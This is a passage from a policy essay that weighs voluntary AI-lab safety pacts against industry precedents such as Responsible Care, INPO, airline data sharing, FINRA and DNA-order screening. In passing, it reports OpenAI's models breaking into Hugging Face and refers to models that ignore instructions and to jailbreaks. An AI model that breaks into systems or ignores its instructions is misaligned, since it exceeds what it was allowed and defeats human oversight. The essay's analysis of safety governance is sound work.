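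Labs that blame antitrust law already have lawful options. Each can slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November when it announced a six-week delay to one model. They can lobby together for a limit that binds them all, such as the one Amodei has proposed. They can also ask the Justice Department for a review letter on the written terms of a pact. Publishing those terms, unlike privately requesting a broad exemption, would let outsiders judge whether the labs wanted permission to reduce a danger or to compete less.

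## How voluntary safety schemes fared in other industries

Lehane cited the airlines as a precedent for the labs' safety talks and said there were "many instances over time where companies are trying to help each other", according to Claims Journal. Several industries have run such schemes for decades, and researchers have measured the results of some. American nuclear plants became much more reliable after their owners began inspecting one another. But chemical companies that signed a safety code seem to have cut pollution more slowly than those that did not.

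Voluntary safety schemes tend to start in industries with poor reputations. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they were imposed only in industries that the public or the government saw as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe. The AI labs' plans for a self-regulatory body became public in similar circumstances, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

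### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together covered more than 100 management practices.

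The codes set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste but chose their own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a member could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, but no outsider had to check the report. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

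King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway, through peer pressure and shared know-how. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports up to 1996, weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect of a factory of its size in the same line of business. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies, 130 of which were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

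Large, well-known companies were more likely to join, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were also more likely to join. Membership may have helped them look like the rest of the industry and given them a defence if something went wrong.

After 1990, members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members sped up their annual cuts in toxic emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members sped theirs up by less than 2. The industry as a whole cut these emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions while falling behind non-members.

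Whether joining made companies worse is less certain. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, members still did no better than non-members relative to their sectors, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a longer record, tried to correct for which companies chose to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

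The same two economists reached almost the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

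Self-interest may explain the contrast. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops production, so a member gains by copying what has prevented explosions at other companies. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If this explanation is right, AI labs will probably learn readily from one another how to prevent failures that drive away customers, and do less about risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

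From 2005, the association required certification by outside auditors. King, who credits his research with helping to bring about reform, was hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he reports that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) detected no effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

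One possible reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have good procedures without cutting its emissions. The White House accord runs a similar risk, because its auditors will check each AI company against that company's own standards.

Responsible Care did more for the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that accidents did more harm to other chemical companies after the industry's crisis, and that this spillover shrank once the programme existed. King and Lenox see a danger in schemes that exist to protect a reputation. Fishermen who overfish run out of fish, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers only if people notice and object, so its trade association can help it by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports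 outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). Without figures for non-members, readers cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear power station joined. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches the operators work and grades the plant. INPO shares the grades with the other utilities but not with the public. Chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil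 Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

The 2010 article attributes INPO's success to this private pressure, as opposed to federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. But a bad grade does cost money, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes grades into account when it sets premiums. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, and plants must carry insurance by law. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute, by now well over $100 million per reactor, if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

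Rees wrote the first detailed account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and judged the organisation a surprising success. According to King and Lenox, he also pointed to a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

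At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shut the plant down. INPO had criticised the plant for years to little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that its management had failed, and the two most senior executives left.

Plants did become more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per plant a year in 1980 to fewer than one by around 2000, and average output rose from about 56% of capacity to about 90%. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements against new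 plants. Both INPO and the NRC missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

INPO is sometimes criticized for doing too much. Devanney complains that it has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork, that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, and that nobody in the system weighs safety against cost. These complaints describe the opposite of a race to the bottom, and they suggest that the utilities could afford to be cautious.

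INPO's leaders described their methods to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission accepted that chief executives can press their peers to do better. It wanted a similar body for oil and gas, but in addition to stronger regulation, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

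### What airlines share

American airlines pool data on near misses, mechanical faults and pilots' mistakes. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the industry and the Federal Aviation Administration set up in 1997, uses such data to decide which hazards to tackle first. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* credits this approach with helping the industry predict dangers instead of reacting to crashes, and proposes an equivalent body for AI.

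Airlines and pilots contribute partly because the FAA generally does not punish unintentional mistakes reported through these programmes, and legal protections limit the public release of the reports. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, holds much of the data and removes identifying details before airlines see the combined results. An airline can therefore learn that crews keep making the same error at a certain airport without learning which airlines those crews work for.

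The team set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and reported a fall of 83% between 1998 and 2008. Airlines also replaced older aircraft in that decade and installed better terrain-warning equipment, some of which the FAA required. The data programmes probably helped, but the fall in deaths does not show how much.

Aviation is a weaker precedent for voluntary coordination than Lehane's remark suggests. An airline cannot fly without an FAA certificate, and the FAA can ground it. A separate government board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. Airlines volunteer information within a system that already requires them to follow detailed rules. A crash at one airline can also make passengers nervous about all of them.

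Aircraft makers, which compete on new designs, have had a harder time. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to a new Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The FAA had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. Pooled data from existing flights could do little to expose a faulty design before it entered service. AI labs are in a similar position when they rush a new model to market.

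### A self-regulatory body with the law behind it

FINRA, the model for the labs' planned standards body, supervises about 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them. It is a private organisation and its members pay for it, but it would have little power without federal law:

- Since 1983, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has had to belong. Before then, a firm could stay out and let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervise it directly.
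- The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them.
- A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public.
- Firms can appeal against FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to the courts.

American stock exchanges have a similar status. A Cato Institute paper that argues for more private regulation describes them as self-regulatory bodies by statute, "under the firm control of the SEC".

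Courts have found limits to FINRA's authority. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. Brokers still have to pay if they want to stay in business, but they can often avoid paying by leaving the industry. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

Even with this backing, a self-regulatory body may be lenient with its members. In the 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which cost investors money. The SEC found in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, which owned Nasdaq, had failed to police them, and made it spend $100 million more on enforcement. Many influential members profited from the practice, so pressure from within the industry was unlikely to stop it.

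The outcome data are mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found new ones in the industry. There is no unregulated group to compare them with, so these figures can't show whether regulation reduced misconduct. The economists could count the cases because advisers' disciplinary records are public, whereas outsiders have no comparable records for AI labs.

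If the labs' planned body expelled a member, that lab could go on selling its models the next day.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of the largest founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes.

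Screening takes money and time, especially when an order looks suspicious and an expert has to review it. A company outside the consortium can skip screening, charge less and deliver sooner. Most customers are ordinary researchers who gain nothing personally from the checks, so they have little reason to pay extra. A would-be attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check and needs to find only one, so high membership gives less protection than it seems to.

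Outsiders rarely learn whether a consortium member screens orders well. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, disguised in simple ways. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped the fragments, including most of the consortium members in the test. The members' software was too easy to fool, and no inspector had made them check it. Undercutting by non-members cannot explain that failure.

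DNA suppliers have cooperated well on fixing flaws in screening software. When Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that the software missed them, several suppliers and software makers patched their tools before Microsoft published the finding in 2025. AI labs share information about jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum in much the same way.

The US government published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, but companies were free to ignore it. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, and in 2025 a presidential order sent that policy back for revision. OpenAI now supports making screening a legal requirement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed a California bill, AB 1864, that would make suppliers and manufacturers of benchtop DNA-making machines follow federal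 screening standards. The machines matter because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering it from anyone. The legislature had passed the bill by September. Lehane takes the same view of AI, writing that voluntary standards should complement mandatory federal rules.

No one is publicly known to have used mail-order DNA in a biological attack. Such attacks are very rare in any case, so the lack of a known one is weak evidence that screening works.

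### What the schemes that held had in common

| Scheme | Shared reputation | Few members | Can others see a breach? | What a breach costs | Regulator in the background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Strong | No | Poorly before 2005 | Very little | Enforces pollution law, not the code | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| INPO | Strong | Yes | Yes, other utilities can | Higher premiums, pressure from peers | Strong | Large gains, cause uncertain |
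| Airline data sharing | Strong | Fairly few | Mostly | Little for honest reports | Strong | Large gains, cause uncertain |
| FINRA | Moderate | No | Often | Fines or loss of the business | Strong | Mixed |
| DNA screening | Weak | Fairly few | Poorly | Loss of membership | Weak | Most suppliers failed a disguised test |

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a safety scheme. Chemical companies shared a reputation as much as utilities and airlines did, but this did not make them follow their code, and it may even have attracted heavy polluters to the scheme. A shared reputation is better at making members comply when one member's failure can shut down the rest, as nuclear utilities feared.

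The number of members in a scheme matters less than whether a company can prosper outside it. FINRA can discipline the thousands of firms it supervises because they cannot do business without belonging to it. The DNA consortium has far fewer members, but their customers can easily buy from companies outside it. Responsible Care covered only about a third of the factories in King and Lenox's data, so most operated outside it. Small membership can still help, since utility executives who all know one another find a bad grade harder to ignore.

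Peer pressure works only if companies can see each other's breaches, but the chemical industry's certificates show that inspection alone may achieve nothing. INPO's teams watch operators at work and grade the plant, and the chief executive then has to face the other utilities. An audit that only confirms that a procedure exists gives other companies little to react to.

Insurance costs and the threat of expulsion support INPO and FINRA, and the absence of such penalties probably weakened Responsible Care. But airlines share data because the FAA withholds punishment for honest reports. Leniency and penalties work together because hiding a serious problem remains risky. For AI, this suggests treating a lab leniently if it promptly reports a dangerous failure and penalizing it heavily if it conceals one.

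The clearest difference between the more and less successful schemes is the presence of a strong regulator. INPO, the airlines and FINRA all operate under an agency that can close a business, while the chemical code and DNA screening have lacked an agency that would enforce their terms. King and Lenox suggest that a scheme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and do not compete with it. Besides regulators, these outsiders could include independent certifiers, campaigners or the press.

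Five cases cannot show that a strong regulator is what made some schemes work better. The schemes that had one also had good information about their members and left companies few ways to stay outside, so any of these features may explain the result. The regulators may also have achieved most of the improvement themselves, with the voluntary schemes adding little. The Nasdaq dealers and the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse showed that having a regulator is not enough.

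### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

Nuclear utilities hardly competed with one another when they founded INPO. Most were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set, and they could often pass the cost of safety on to customers. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to avoid an accident. King and Lenox list this lack of competition as one reason INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

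From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and nearly half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these reactors did not get worse, and may have improved on some measures. This shows that companies can compete on price without abandoning safety habits they already have. It helps that a reactor earns money only while it runs, so its owner loses heavily from any fault that shuts it down.

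But power companies do not compete to stay ahead of one another. A reactor that closes for a month loses about a twelfth of its year's output, then sells electricity to the same market as before. An AI lab that pauses for a month may find that a rival has released a better model and taken its customers. In Gan's model, this loss of position accounts for most of the harm that delay does to a lab. INPO had to persuade utilities to spend money on safety, which is easier than persuading a company to fall behind its rivals. Boeing's situation with the 737 MAX was closer to that of the labs, and even a powerful regulator did not prevent the crashes.

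INPO's inspectors also work with technology that changes slowly. Most American reactors are decades old, and a good operator from one plant can recognise bad practice at another. INPO visits each plant every two years. An AI lab may release several generations of models in that time, and its testers still disagree about what a safe result looks like. Embedding evaluators in labs would partly solve the timing problem, but they would still lack agreed criteria for judging safety.

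Airlines learned from small errors on a vast number of ordinary flights, and those errors rarely killed anyone. Labs can learn the same way from jailbreaks, attempted break-ins and models that ignore instructions, all of which happen often enough to study. This approach helps less with disasters that have no frequent, milder version. Nuclear utilities and chemical companies set up their safety schemes after an accident had frightened them, but labs cannot count on their first serious accident being small enough to learn from.

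Foreign competition makes a voluntary scheme harder to sustain for AI labs than for nuclear operators. A badly run reactor in another country cannot sell its power in Pennsylvania, but a Chinese developer can offer its models to American customers almost immediately. Even if every American lab joined a scheme, they could still face the same problem as the DNA consortium's members, who compete with suppliers that never agreed to the checks.

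The labs resemble the utilities more than the chemical companies in that there are few of them and a serious accident at one would hurt them all. One of Saeri and colleagues' panellists proposed a jointly owned insurance company for AI developers, and the utilities' mutual insurer is an existing example. The insurer has influence because the law requires plants to carry insurance and makes every owner share the cost of a large accident. If AI labs could operate without insurance, a lab that disliked its premium could cancel its policy.
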